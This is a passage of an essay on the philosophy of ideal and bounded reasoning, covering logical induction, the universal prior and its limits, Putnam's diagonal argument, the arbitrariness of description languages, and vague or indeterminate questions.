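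Garber's remedy is to model only the problem at hand and to treat "h entails e" as a sentence with no inner structure, which may be true or false like "it is raining". His one special constraint is that anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" must be certain of e. Garber proves that credences can satisfy this constraint and the laws of probability while giving such sentences values strictly between 0 and 1, apart from one trivial kind of case. A scientist can then learn a logical fact by ordinary updating. But almost any starting value is allowed, so the scheme offers little guidance on how confident to be before finding a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Hacking's approach, which relaxes the rule about implication until the agent has proved the implication.

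### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer this question using a model of a market. Every day a reasoner sets prices for mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow, mechanical process proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs that must choose their trades in polynomial time, meaning that their running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

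A reasoner who priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. For a similar reason, the price of every sentence must eventually settle. If a price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60 forever, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method can meet this standard. It combines all the traders into one, giving each a limited budget, and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. A good deal follows from the standard alone:

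- In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities promptly, even when the proofs are extremely long.
- If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the reasoner comes to give about 10 per cent to each possible value.
- The reasoner learns that two claims exclude each other, such as "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", before it can run the program.

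These guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor may have unreasonable prices for any finite length of time, and the known bounds on how fast it improves are poor. It also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner, and logical inductors have the first 12. No computable method could have all 17. One of them, for example, is to approach certainty about a general claim as the set of checked cases grows to include every case, and no computable method can do this while also being fully consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure whether logical induction solves the problem of old evidence.

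A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adds a theory of choice for agents with similarly limited computation. Its example is a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, which is almost certainly infeasible. The sensible choice is the sure 0.6, because a digit that nobody can predict is worth about 0.5.

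Their theory justifies such choices over a long series of offers. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a forecast of its reward. The agent's own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of the forecasts in those tests grows without limit.

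Suppose every round offers a choice between a new distant digit of π and a varying sure payment. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect exactly that much" is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect slightly less than a half" earns more on average than it predicts, so the agent's estimates must also come close to a half or exceed it. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn, on average, the larger of the payment and a half. To do that, it must take the digit when the payment is below a half and the payment when it is above a half, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

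Oesterheld and colleagues don't offer a rule for a single bet, and they argue that no theory could determine how best to spend, for instance, ten hours of computing on any given problem. One reason for such caution, given in MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), is that the best method for any single mathematical question is the one that happens to have the right answer built in, so one can sensibly compare methods only over a class of questions.

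### Whether uncertainty about mathematics is confusion

Someone who assigns 10 per cent credence to the 87,653rd digit of π being a 7 knows what a digit is, which ten answers are possible and what sort of calculation would settle the matter. They lack computation but are not conceptually confused. The same is true of most conjectures. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by 2, a claim they already understood. MacFie observes that this kind of uncertainty disappears if one allows arbitrary computations.

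Limited computation can still cause real confusion. Suppose an agent knows some facts about "the smallest prime above a million" and others about "1,000,003", but has never worked out that these are the same number. If it has a credence of 0.3 that they are the same, it is merely uncertain. But if it counts them as two primes, it has mistaken one number for two. An ideal reasoner can't make this mistake, because it knows every true identity between numbers. This is perhaps the clearest example of a confusion that depends on limited computation.

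Some mathematical sentences are harder to classify because the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute them. The usual example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The probability a logical inductor assigns to such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. MacFie avoids these sentences because a bet on one may have no defined payoff. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer that the axioms fail to capture, or has no answer until somebody says more about what counts as a set. An ideal reasoner would know that no proof exists either way, but it couldn't infer from this which view is right. It would be confused only if it took one of them for granted and that view was wrong.

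### Philosophy as slow problem solving

The questions that people find most confusing may, like the unknown digits of π, remain unanswered because no one has done enough computation. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* comes close to this view when it compares philosophy to a very slow general-purpose problem solver. People can sometimes notice that a case is unlike those they have learned from, and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. Dai thinks people put so much philosophical effort into finding faster methods because the reasoning that follows is slow. For example, philosophers once tackled questions about nature one at a time, and later worked out how science should proceed.

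Dai compares the process to a General Turing Machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a computer that can revise its earlier output. It counts as solving a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct. Such a machine can determine whether any program ever halts. It prints "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program halts. The final output is always right, but someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it is final. Dai sees philosophy as similar, since people keep revising their views in response to new arguments and never know whether they have finished.

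An ideal reasoner would know immediately whether such a process settles, and on what answer. But the comparison doesn't establish that philosophical debates settle, or that people who start from different intuitions would reach the same answer. It also isn't obvious that philosophy solves problems at all. One reader replied to Dai that philosophers are good at asking questions and splitting off manageable pieces for the sciences, but very bad at finding answers.

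Another reader, replying to an earlier essay of Dai's, connected philosophy more directly with people's urge to find simple approximations. When people apply this urge to their own decisions, they get many rules, some narrow ("chocolate is usually nice") and some very general ("if I prefer A to B and B to C, I usually prefer A to C"). On this view, philosophy is the name for the most general rules. A creature that made decisions differently but had the same urge to simplify would be equally good at philosophy but would arrive at different ideas.

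This fits many actual puzzles, which arise when two rules of thumb that usually agree give different answers in an unusual case. For example, we can judge whether there is a sound by whether the air vibrates or by whether someone hears it, and these tests disagree when a tree falls unheard. It also fits a third reader's suggestion that people who find some data complicated suspect that they have run two variables together, and try to separate them so that each is simple. A reasoner that never approximates would have no rules of thumb that could conflict, so it would not need philosophy in this sense. It could still use a model of human beings to predict exactly which puzzles they would run into.

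The suggestion explains why people have the general rules they have, but it does not explain what those rules approximate, which is what some philosophical questions are about. If "I usually prefer A to C" summarizes a person's choices, an ideal reasoner can replace the summary with the choices, but it is less clear what it would replace "pain is usually bad" with.

### Whether confusion ever runs out

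All these accounts treat confusion as a drawback of using little computation. In *confusion isn't going away*, Kaarel Hänni disputes the idea that minds will gradually get rid of it. Hänni accepts that people become less confused about any particular question over time. But their interests grow with their understanding, and they are drawn to what still confuses them because that is where they can make progress. Mathematics and technology provide an endless supply of confusing questions. For example, someone trying to prove a theorem is probably still confused about related matters, because otherwise they would already have finished the proof.

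Hänni pictures this geometrically, with understanding as a blob that expands in a space with very many dimensions. Any given point ends up deep inside the blob, yet most of the blob is always near its surface. In a ball with *d* dimensions, the share of the volume that lies within 1 per cent of the radius from the surface is 1 − 0.99ᵈ. That is about 3 per cent in three dimensions, 63 per cent in a hundred, and more than 99.99 per cent in a thousand. Hänni gives this as an illustration rather than an argument, since nothing guarantees that understanding has such a shape.

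The note's other claim is that some confusion is useful. Hänni thinks of words less as labels and more as tools or components, which should be able to take on new meanings and combine in new ways. For example, "planet" once covered every light that wandered among the stars, including the Sun and the Moon. After Copernicus, astronomers stopped counting those two as planets and started counting the Earth. Nobody had specified in advance how the concept should change, and an astronomer who had insisted on the exact old meaning would have had to start again with a new word. Hänni expects any attempt to express all confusion as probabilities over statements in some perfectly clear language to fail, because confusion helps in many different ways. But Hänni accepts that it makes sense to give probabilities to fairly clear statements, as people do in prediction markets.

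These are good reasons to expect that bounded minds will always have something to be confused about. A result by Oesterheld and colleagues also supports this conclusion. If one of their agents covers every hypothesis that a computer can run within some time limit, the agent itself can't run within that limit, provided it regularly has a real choice and room to do better. However much computing power such an agent has, the set it checks will leave out some methods that need as much computation as its own. A mind that grows will therefore keep meeting ways of thinking it could not have assessed before, though being unable to assess them isn't the same as being confused.

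Most of Hänni's argument doesn't carry over to an ideal reasoner. An endless supply of theorems is no problem for a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Flexible concepts are valuable because adapting an old concept takes less work than building a new one, and because people can't list all the possible meanings in advance. But a reasoner with a universal prior considers every computable alternative from the start.

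One of Hänni's predictions does seem to hold for the universal mixture, though. Hänni suspects that an advanced mind built with a clear structure that officially allowed only one kind of confusion would end up with other kinds embedded inside that structure. The universal mixture has a clear structure, and some of its programs learn as people do, with half-formed concepts that they revise as they go. Such a muddled learner may well be shorter than a program that states the exact laws behind the data. If the learner is 1,000 bits long and the exact program is 1,500, the exact program starts with 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the learner's weight. It overtakes the learner only after the learner's predictions have lost 500 bits more than its own. If the learner is good, that can take a long time, and until then the ideal reasoner gives the learner more weight than the exact program, even though the reasoner has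 unlimited computation.

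## What the universal prior leaves out or leaves arbitrary

A muddled learner in the mixture can outweigh the exact laws for a long time, but the mixture includes those laws, and they will eventually overtake the learner. A hypothesis outside the mixture can never gain any weight. The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, so it can leave out only what no program can express. Whether this omission matters depends on an argument that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

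### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to write down a formal rule for learning from experience. Putnam required that such a rule eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer be able to follow it. No rule can meet both requirements, as Sterkenburg proves in a few lines.

For any computable predictor of binary sequences, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Each digit of the sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, given the digits so far, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this sequence because it can compute the predictor's forecasts, but the predictor never assigns the actual next digit a probability above 1/2.

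One can construct a sequence that defeats Laplace's rule of succession by always choosing the digit the rule considers less likely, and 0 when there is a tie. The rule starts by giving each digit a probability of 1/2, so the first digit is 0. It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next digit is 1. With one of each, the probabilities return to 1/2, and the next digit is 0. Continuing this way produces the obvious pattern 010101 and so on. Adding "alternating" to the predictor's list of hypotheses fixes this failure, but the improved predictor is also computable, so the same method produces a new sequence that defeats it.

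The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit, while the program that prints the sequence loses none. After *n* digits, the predictor has given the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. So every computable predictor leaves out at least one computable hypothesis.

The diagonal argument fails against the universal mixture only because the mixture is not computable. No program can generate the sequence that defeats the mixture, so that sequence is not one of the patterns the mixture was supposed to detect.

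### Why weaker standards of computability do not help

It would be more satisfying to find a class of methods that goes slightly beyond what computers can do and contains its own best member. Levin's version of the universal prior, which keeps the programs that get stuck, seems to offer this. We can approximate the probability it gives to a sequence by running all the programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed the sequence so far. The total never falls and tends to the right value, although nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Distributions that a computer can approach from below in this way are called semi-computable. Levin's prior belongs to this class and dominates every distribution in it.

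Sterkenburg points out that the success does not extend to predictions. The probability that a 1 comes next is the probability of the sequence with a 1 added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. As the computer works, its estimates of both probabilities rise, so their ratio can rise or fall.

To prove that no better method of approach exists, suppose a computer could approach the predictions from below. A program could then write 1s while improving its estimates of the probability that the predictor gives to another 1, until one estimate exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is a computable pattern and the predictor detects those. Since the estimates come from below, the predictor's actual probability also exceeds 1/2. The program then writes a 0, goes back to writing 1s until an estimate exceeds 1/2 again, writes another 0, and so on. The whole sequence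 is computable, yet the predictor gives each 0 a probability below 1/2, so its forecasts never settle on the right digits. This contradicts the assumption that it detects every computable pattern.

The predictions are therefore only "limit-computable": a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but any guess may be worse than the one before. If the class is widened again to include all limit-computable methods, Putnam's original argument applies again, with a device that can tell which programs halt in place of the ordinary computer. Sterkenburg shows that these two arguments together cover every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard scale of how far a problem lies beyond computation, so no level has a predictor that is both universal for its class and a member of it.

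Anyone who uses such a method must decide at each step when to stop improving the estimate and announce a forecast. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. An ideal reasoner doesn't have this problem, since it has the exact values. Even for such a reasoner, though, a universal prior is universal only for some class, and there are well-defined possibilities outside that class.

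### The box that is always right

Dai (2005) tells a story about one such possibility in *is induction unformalizable?* Aliens tell humanity that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. The aliens supply one free sample, which nobody may open and which answers one question an hour. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes.

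Many people are ready to buy, but an AI with a universal prior is in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud, and it forbids the sale. It assigns the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the sample's record to chance. Dai concludes that people's intuitive notion of learning from experience goes beyond the formal one, because enough evidence could convince people that such a box exists.

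However, the mathematics implies that the ideal reasoner would forecast the box's answers extremely well, rather than treat them as pure chance. Suppose the scientists ask the box about the first million programs on some standard list. Anyone who knew how many of them halt could work out every answer by running them all side by side until that many had stopped, since the rest never will. That number takes only 20 bits to write down. The mixture contains a short program with the right number built in, so the ideal reasoner's total loss over the million answers is at most the length of that program, which is well under 100 bits plus a fixed set of instructions. Someone who treated each answer as a coin toss would lose a million bits.

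The reasoner still could not believe the aliens' claim that their box solves the halting problem. No program can agree with the box about every program, because it would then solve the halting problem itself, and any probabilistic hypothesis gives an endless run of correct answers a probability of zero. The reasoner is therefore certain that the box will eventually give a wrong answer or stop answering, however long it has been right. This certainty is even odder because an ideal reasoner knows every mathematical truth and could have answered the questions itself.

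A richer prior has the same problem with more powerful devices. Dai considers basing the prior on computers that have a halting box built in, but this prior gives no credence to a device that solves the halting problem for *those* computers. Dai had earlier proposed weighting each object by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory. This covers halting boxes of every grade, but it gives zero credence to a device that can decide any statement of set theory. Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, traces this to Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. Such a language therefore cannot describe a device that recognises which of its statements are true.

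One reader of the list replied that zero may be the correct credence, because a device that correctly answers every question about the universe could not consistently exist inside it, since somebody could ask it whether it is about to answer "no". Dai answered that the device in the example only evaluates statements in a particular logic, not statements about the universe or itself. If he is right, the hypothesis makes sense, and the prior leaves out something that could be true.

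### An argument from Berry's paradox

Dai also gives a general argument that no definable prior is universal. It draws on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to define the number in under twenty words. In the 2009 discussion of the paradox, Dai takes any definable probability distribution P over the whole numbers and considers "the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3". (3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s.) That phrase is a short description of the number, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give the number a higher probability than P does.

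Abram Demski, whose doubts about computable universes had started the discussion, asked whether the argument needs the assumption that short descriptions deserve high probability. Dai replied with a version that needs only dominance, the property that a prior never falls below a fixed fraction of its rivals. Smaller numbers show how it works. For each *n*, find the smallest number to which P gives less than 8⁻ⁿ, which must exist because the probabilities sum to 1. Build a rival distribution that gives this number a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. If P gives 1, 2, 3 and so on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the numbers picked out are 4, 7, 10 and so on:

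| Number | Probability under P | Probability under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1/4 | 32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 128 |

The ratio grows without limit, so no fixed fraction works and P does not dominate its rival. The same construction works for any definable P, using P to define the rival. This applies Putnam's trick to definitions instead of programs.

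A commenter on Dai's essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* objected that defining something is not the same as computing it. The universal prior is guaranteed to dominate only computable distributions. If P is the universal prior, the rival is not computable, so the guarantee still holds. That is correct, and it means the argument does not show that the prior fails by its own standard. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks in response how anyone can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let somebody build a device that finds the number and presents it to us. The argument works only if that possibility deserves some credence. Someone who is certain that nature is computable can dismiss it, but it's hard to see what could justify that certainty.

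### The exchange of 2009

In that discussion, Yudkowsky defended the prior by arguing that it need only match every computable way of reasoning, whatever the universe is like. Demski agreed but added that this does not single out Solomonoff's prior, since some uncomputable distributions dominate it in turn. Dai looked for a contest that the mixture would lose.

The first attempt was the hostile world in which "always predict 0" makes more correct guesses than the mixture, though it doesn't beat the mixture on log loss. Yudkowsky thought it unfair to judge a method by its performance against a strictly more intelligent adversary.

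Dai then argued that the bound on log loss does not cover people whose probabilities are defined but not computable. Dai's example uses the busy beaver numbers, where BB(*n*) is the longest time that a simple halting machine with *n* internal states can run. These numbers grow faster than any function a program can compute. A person might believe that the next digit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and learn that a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The bet is clearly worth taking, even though the person can't calculate either number.

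Yudkowsky wanted a concrete decision problem, preferably without a malicious superintelligence. Demski suggested that the person's probabilities were "incompletely specified", meaning that one can prove only some facts about them, and found it hard to see how they would lead to action. Dai produced a game the next day.

Players bet on each digit of a sequence made of runs of 1s, with a single 0 after each run. The runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In every round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the digit is. Betting on 0 therefore makes sense only when the probability of a 0 exceeds 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A person who knows how the sequence works can see that, after the first few runs, betting on 1 forever is best, because each run is so much longer than the last.

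The mixture does worse. After a run ends, it gives a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to every length for the next run that can be described briefly enough in terms of the earlier ones, such as twice the last run or its square. It bets on 0 at each of those lengths and wins nothing. The next run ends at a length with no such short description, so the mixture wins nothing there either. Each losing bet sets it back by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it keeps making them, so it falls behind by an amount that grows without limit.

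None of this contradicts the bound on log loss. Giving a 0 a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹ when a 1 follows adds almost nothing to log loss, but it is enough to change the bet. The comparison is fair even though the person knows the rule of the game and the mixture has to learn it, because the mixture was supposed to catch up with any rival, however well informed, after a fixed amount of extra loss. Dai's example shows that this holds for forecasts but not for every kind of decision. The counterexample is nearly harmless, since the runs soon become too long for any physical being to sit through and the stakes are less than 10⁻³⁰ of the prize.

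### Blindness or confusion

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai drew the broader conclusion that an agent built to maximise expected utility under the universal prior would be highly intelligent but incapable of philosophy. Humans invented probability, then Bayesian updating, then the universal prior, and then found reasons to think that this prior is wrong or incomplete. The agent could never take the last step, because it "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". Dai also suggests that the prior is objectively wrong, so that a mind unable to see this is defective rather than merely different, but wonders how one could tell.

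A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked what "realizing that a prior is wrong" could mean for a Bayesian agent, since the prior determines how the agent's beliefs change. If the prior determines every change of belief, then a defect in it is permanent, which was Dai's complaint. Yudkowsky instead replied that the defect does no harm, because a prior that forecasts as well as any person lacks nothing that matters.

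Yudkowsky has the stronger case about forecasting. The universal prior forecasts the halting box very well, even though the box was designed to be a hard case for it. But because the forecasts are so good, the reasoner would never find out that its list of hypotheses leaves out the true one. A reasoner can tell that a hypothesis is failing when it predicts much worse than it should if it were true, and Bayes' rule provides no other way to tell. The rule compares the hypotheses on the list only with one another, and "none of the above" can't be added to the list because it doesn't assign probabilities to observations.

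The reasoner is missing a hypothesis. It understands the question "Is the box right about every program?" and could state the aliens' claim exactly, but its prior gives that claim no weight. The question is well defined, because each program either halts or runs forever. More answers from the box would not help, and the reasoner already has all the computation it could use.

"Blindness" is therefore a better word than "confusion", though it makes the condition sound milder than it is. A person who has never thought of halting boxes has no opinion about them, whereas an ideal reasoner has considered everything its prior implies and is certain that there are none. If there is one, the reasoner holds a false belief with total confidence. That belief can still be clear, just as someone who is wrongly certain that there are no black swans need not be confused about what a swan is.

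Yudkowsky's reading of the prior softens this. If the programs are ways of forecasting, not descriptions of possible worlds, then a reasoner that gives no weight to an uncomputable program makes no claim about what the box is. It has excellent forecasts but no belief, true or false, about what the box is.

People may be in the same position. Another commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* described "self-shadowing" blind spots, which prevent their owner from ever noticing them. People would not know about their own, so having found and corrected many mistakes shows only that some of their blind spots are not of this kind. The ideal reasoner differs in that others can prove exactly where its blind spot lies.

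### The choice of programming language

A prior can also distribute weight badly among the hypotheses it includes. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, but the program for a given rule can be short in one programming language and long in another.

The choice of language can change a rule's weight only by a limited factor. Any general-purpose language can express an interpreter for any other, which is a program that runs programs written in that other language. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, a rule that takes L bits in the second language takes at most L + 1,000 in the first, because the interpreter can be put in front of the program. So the rule's weight in the first language is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times its weight in the second. In forecasting, the choice of language therefore adds at most 1,000 bits to a reasoner's total log loss. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, and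 two reasoners whose odds differ by that factor agree on very little until the evidence comes in.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a string of ten 0s. In an ordinary language such as Python, a program that prints 0s for ever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s, because the second has to count. A universal prior based on Python would therefore give a higher probability to another 0 than to a 1. But somebody could design a language in which "ten 0s and then 1s" is a basic instruction and "0s for ever" needs a longer program. Neth calls such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the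 next one.

Suppose the steady rule takes 20 bits in the natural language and the switching rule takes 60, and these lengths are reversed in the gruesome language. After ten 0s, the reasoner using the natural language favours the steady rule by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one, and the reasoner using the gruesome language favours the switching rule by the same factor. If the eleventh digit is 0, the gruesome reasoner incurs a log loss of up to about 40 bits and drops the switching rule. That settles this disagreement, but another language makes "eleven 0s and then 1s" basic.

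Sterkenburg explains why the limit of 1,000 bits helps so little. For any two languages fixed in advance, the disagreement per digit shrinks toward zero as the evidence grows. But if one chooses the languages after fixing the evidence, the disagreement "can be literally anything". Anybody who has to make a prediction is in this second situation, because they have a finite amount of evidence and still have to choose a language.

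If two hypotheses will always make the same predictions, no evidence can change the odds that the description language gave them. Dai's list of open problems includes how Solomonoff's method applies to the question of whether the universe runs on physics without a creator or is a simulation. To the extent that the two answers predict the same experiences, two ideal reasoners could share all the evidence there will ever be and remain practically certain of opposite conclusions, because one started with a language that makes creators easy to describe. A reader of the list suggested that every language has some such bias. English makes it easy to talk about minds, Turing machines favour worlds made of separate cells, and a language built for calculus would favour smooth fields.

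### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually answer the objection about language by pointing out that all universal priors dominate one another, so reasoners who start from different ones will, with probability 1, come to agree as evidence accumulates. They usually answer the objection about computability by saying that the prior, though uncomputable, can be approximated, for example by limiting how long each program may run.

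Neth argues that the replies undermine each other. A usable approximation must be computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. A different approximation gives zero to a different sequence, and may give the first one a positive probability. If two reasoners disagree about what is possible, the theorem guaranteeing agreement no longer applies.

Evidence can even increase disagreement between such reasoners. Suppose Ann is certain that a sequence comes from a fair coin, while Ben has a credence of 1/2 in a fair coin and 1/2 in "0s for ever". If they then see ten 0s in a row, Ben's credence in "0s for ever" rises to 1024/1025, and it approaches 1 as the run continues, while Ann's stays at zero. Their disagreement approaches the maximum possible, although they have seen the same digits. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that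 generalizes this example. If one reasoner gives some credence to a possibility that the other excludes, the first must also give some credence to their ending up in maximal disagreement.

If we accepted only approximations that exclude the same sequences, they would converge, but they would all exclude some computable pattern in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Its defenders therefore have to choose between a method that guarantees agreement but that nobody can use, and a usable method whose results may depend forever on an arbitrary choice.

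The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who recommends the universal prior as a guide for people or machines. It does not affect the ideal reasoner, which can use the uncomputable prior and keep the guarantee. But as Neth notes, long-run agreement is no reason to prefer green to grue after observing finitely many emeralds.

### Whether "Which hypothesis is simplest?" has an answer

People usually defend the universal prior as a precise form of Ockham's preference for simple explanations. So an ideal reasoner might ask which of two hypotheses that fit the evidence is simpler, such as "0s for ever" and "ten 0s and then 1s". The answer depends on the programming language used to describe them. Once someone specifies a language, the question is which hypothesis has the shorter program, and an ideal reasoner knows the answer. Until then, the question is ill-defined, like whether a falling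 tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and no observation or calculation will settle it.

Spreading credence over several languages does not remove the arbitrariness. The reasoner would need weights for the languages, and averaging over them produces another universal prior, as arbitrary as the ones that went into it. The reader who complained about the biases of languages found that learning which language is best looks a lot like learning which theory is true. The evidence can favour languages in which successful theories are short, but only after somebody has chosen the initial weights.

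The weight of a single hypothesis is also partly arbitrary, because different weights can produce the same forecasts. Suppose a mixture gives hypothesis A a weight of 1/2, B a weight of 1/4, and C a weight of 1/4, where C is itself an equal mixture of A and B. A mixture that gives A 5/8 and B 3/8 and leaves C out makes the same forecasts, so they don't determine whether the credence in A is 1/2 or 5/8. The universal mixture contains many hypotheses like C. Sterkenburg describes a related theorem, which shows that one can obtain the same class of priors without using coin tosses to weight the programs. A shorter program then need not get more weight, so the preference for short programs also depends on how one writes the priors down.

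An ideal reasoner can accept this arbitrariness without being confused. It needs some starting weights, and it can use the ones its language supplies while knowing that another language would have supplied others. It would be confused if it thought there was a further fact about which language measures simplicity *correctly*, and that its own odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one had nearly settled the matter. The definition of an ideal reasoner doesn't make it commit this error, but updating wouldn't correct the error if it did, because evidence can't change the odds between two hypotheses that make the same predictions.

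## Vague terms and mistaken identity

"Simpler" has no settled meaning until somebody chooses a programming language, and many everyday words are similarly unsettled in borderline cases. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows the position and thickness of every hair on a man's head, and also how any English speaker would describe him. If the man is a borderline case, the reasoner may still have no answer to "Is he bald?" More observation won't help, and neither will unlimited computation, because there is nothing left to work out.

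### Whether borderline questions have answers

Some philosophers think that such questions have answers that nobody can discover. Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) responds to Timothy Williamson's argument for this view. In this argument, Joe is a borderline case of being rich. Either he is rich or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't, so there is a fact about whether he is rich. The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no question. If it is sound, there are no ill-defined questions, and an ideal reasoner with no view about Joe merely lacks information.

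Field finds this conclusion "beyond belief", because science needs the distinction it erases, between a fact nobody can discover and there being no fact at all. There are facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody could ever observe. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no measurement could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was any fact to measure. Physicists have nearly always treated that disagreement as real.

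Field accepts that Joe is either rich or not rich, but rejects the step from "Joe is rich" to "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich". Dietz, a critic of Field's account, illustrates the puzzle this leaves with a man called Alfred. If it is indefinite whether Alfred is bald, there seems to be no point in wondering whether he is. Yet by logic, he must be either bald or not bald, so it is unclear why we shouldn't wonder which.

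### Credences that sum to less than 1

Field answers that a reasoner's credence in a claim should equal the probability that the claim is *determinately* true. Suppose Sam is secretive about money, and the probability is 0.2 that he is determinately rich, 0.3 that he is determinately not rich, and 0.5 that he is a borderline case. Suppose also that an heiress has inherited either millions or nothing, with equal probability.

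| Person | Credence in "rich" | Credence in "not rich" | Sum of the two | Credence in "rich or not rich" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heiress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Joe, certainly a borderline case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a reasoner's credences in a claim and its negation sum to less than 1, the shortfall measures how far the reasoner treats the question as having no answer. A credence of 0 in "Joe is rich" doesn't amount to confidence that Joe is not rich, because "Joe is not rich" also gets 0. Under this rule, the listener who gave the unheard tree a 0.6 chance of having made a sound, and sent for a recording device, would instead have credence 0 in both answers and no reason to send for the device.

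The rule also covers cases that don't involve fuzzy edges. In an example Field borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandom, an isolated community develops complex numbers independently and calls the two square roots of −1 "slash" and "backslash". We call them *i* and −*i*. Swapping *i* and −*i* throughout any mathematical sentence doesn't change whether it is true. So a reasoner who knows all of mathematics still can't say whether slash is *i* or −*i*. It should give each answer a credence of 0, and give "slash is one or the other" a credence of 1.

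Field takes a similar view of the continuum hypothesis, which can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. A mathematician whose credences in the hypothesis and its negation sum to 1 may look for evidence about which is true, but one who thinks the concept of a set is indeterminate will regard talk of evidence as misguided and consider both possibilities worth developing.

Field's rule breaks probabilism, under which credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1. Other philosophers keep probabilism and match credence to the degree of determinacy, so that a clear borderline case gets about 0.5. Joe then gets the same credences as the heiress, and the two cases differ only in what could change those credences. A bank statement might settle the question about the heiress, but no document could settle the one about Joe. Under Field's rule, the credences themselves differ.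 But either rule lets a reasoner treat an ill-defined question correctly, and a strict Bayesian who spread credence over "rich" and "not rich" would be confused only if it expected some fact to decide between them.

### Degrees of truth

Field keeps logic unchanged but changes the rules for calculating degrees of belief. Ngo, the critic of ideal Bayesian reasoning, proposed in 2024 to change the idea of truth instead, by allowing claims to be partly true, on a scale from false in almost every sense to true in almost every sense. The scale is meant to cover approximations and context-dependent words as well as vague ones. For example, if the only water in a fridge is in the cells of an eggplant, "there is water in the fridge" is true in one sense, but someone who asked and was told this would feel cheated.

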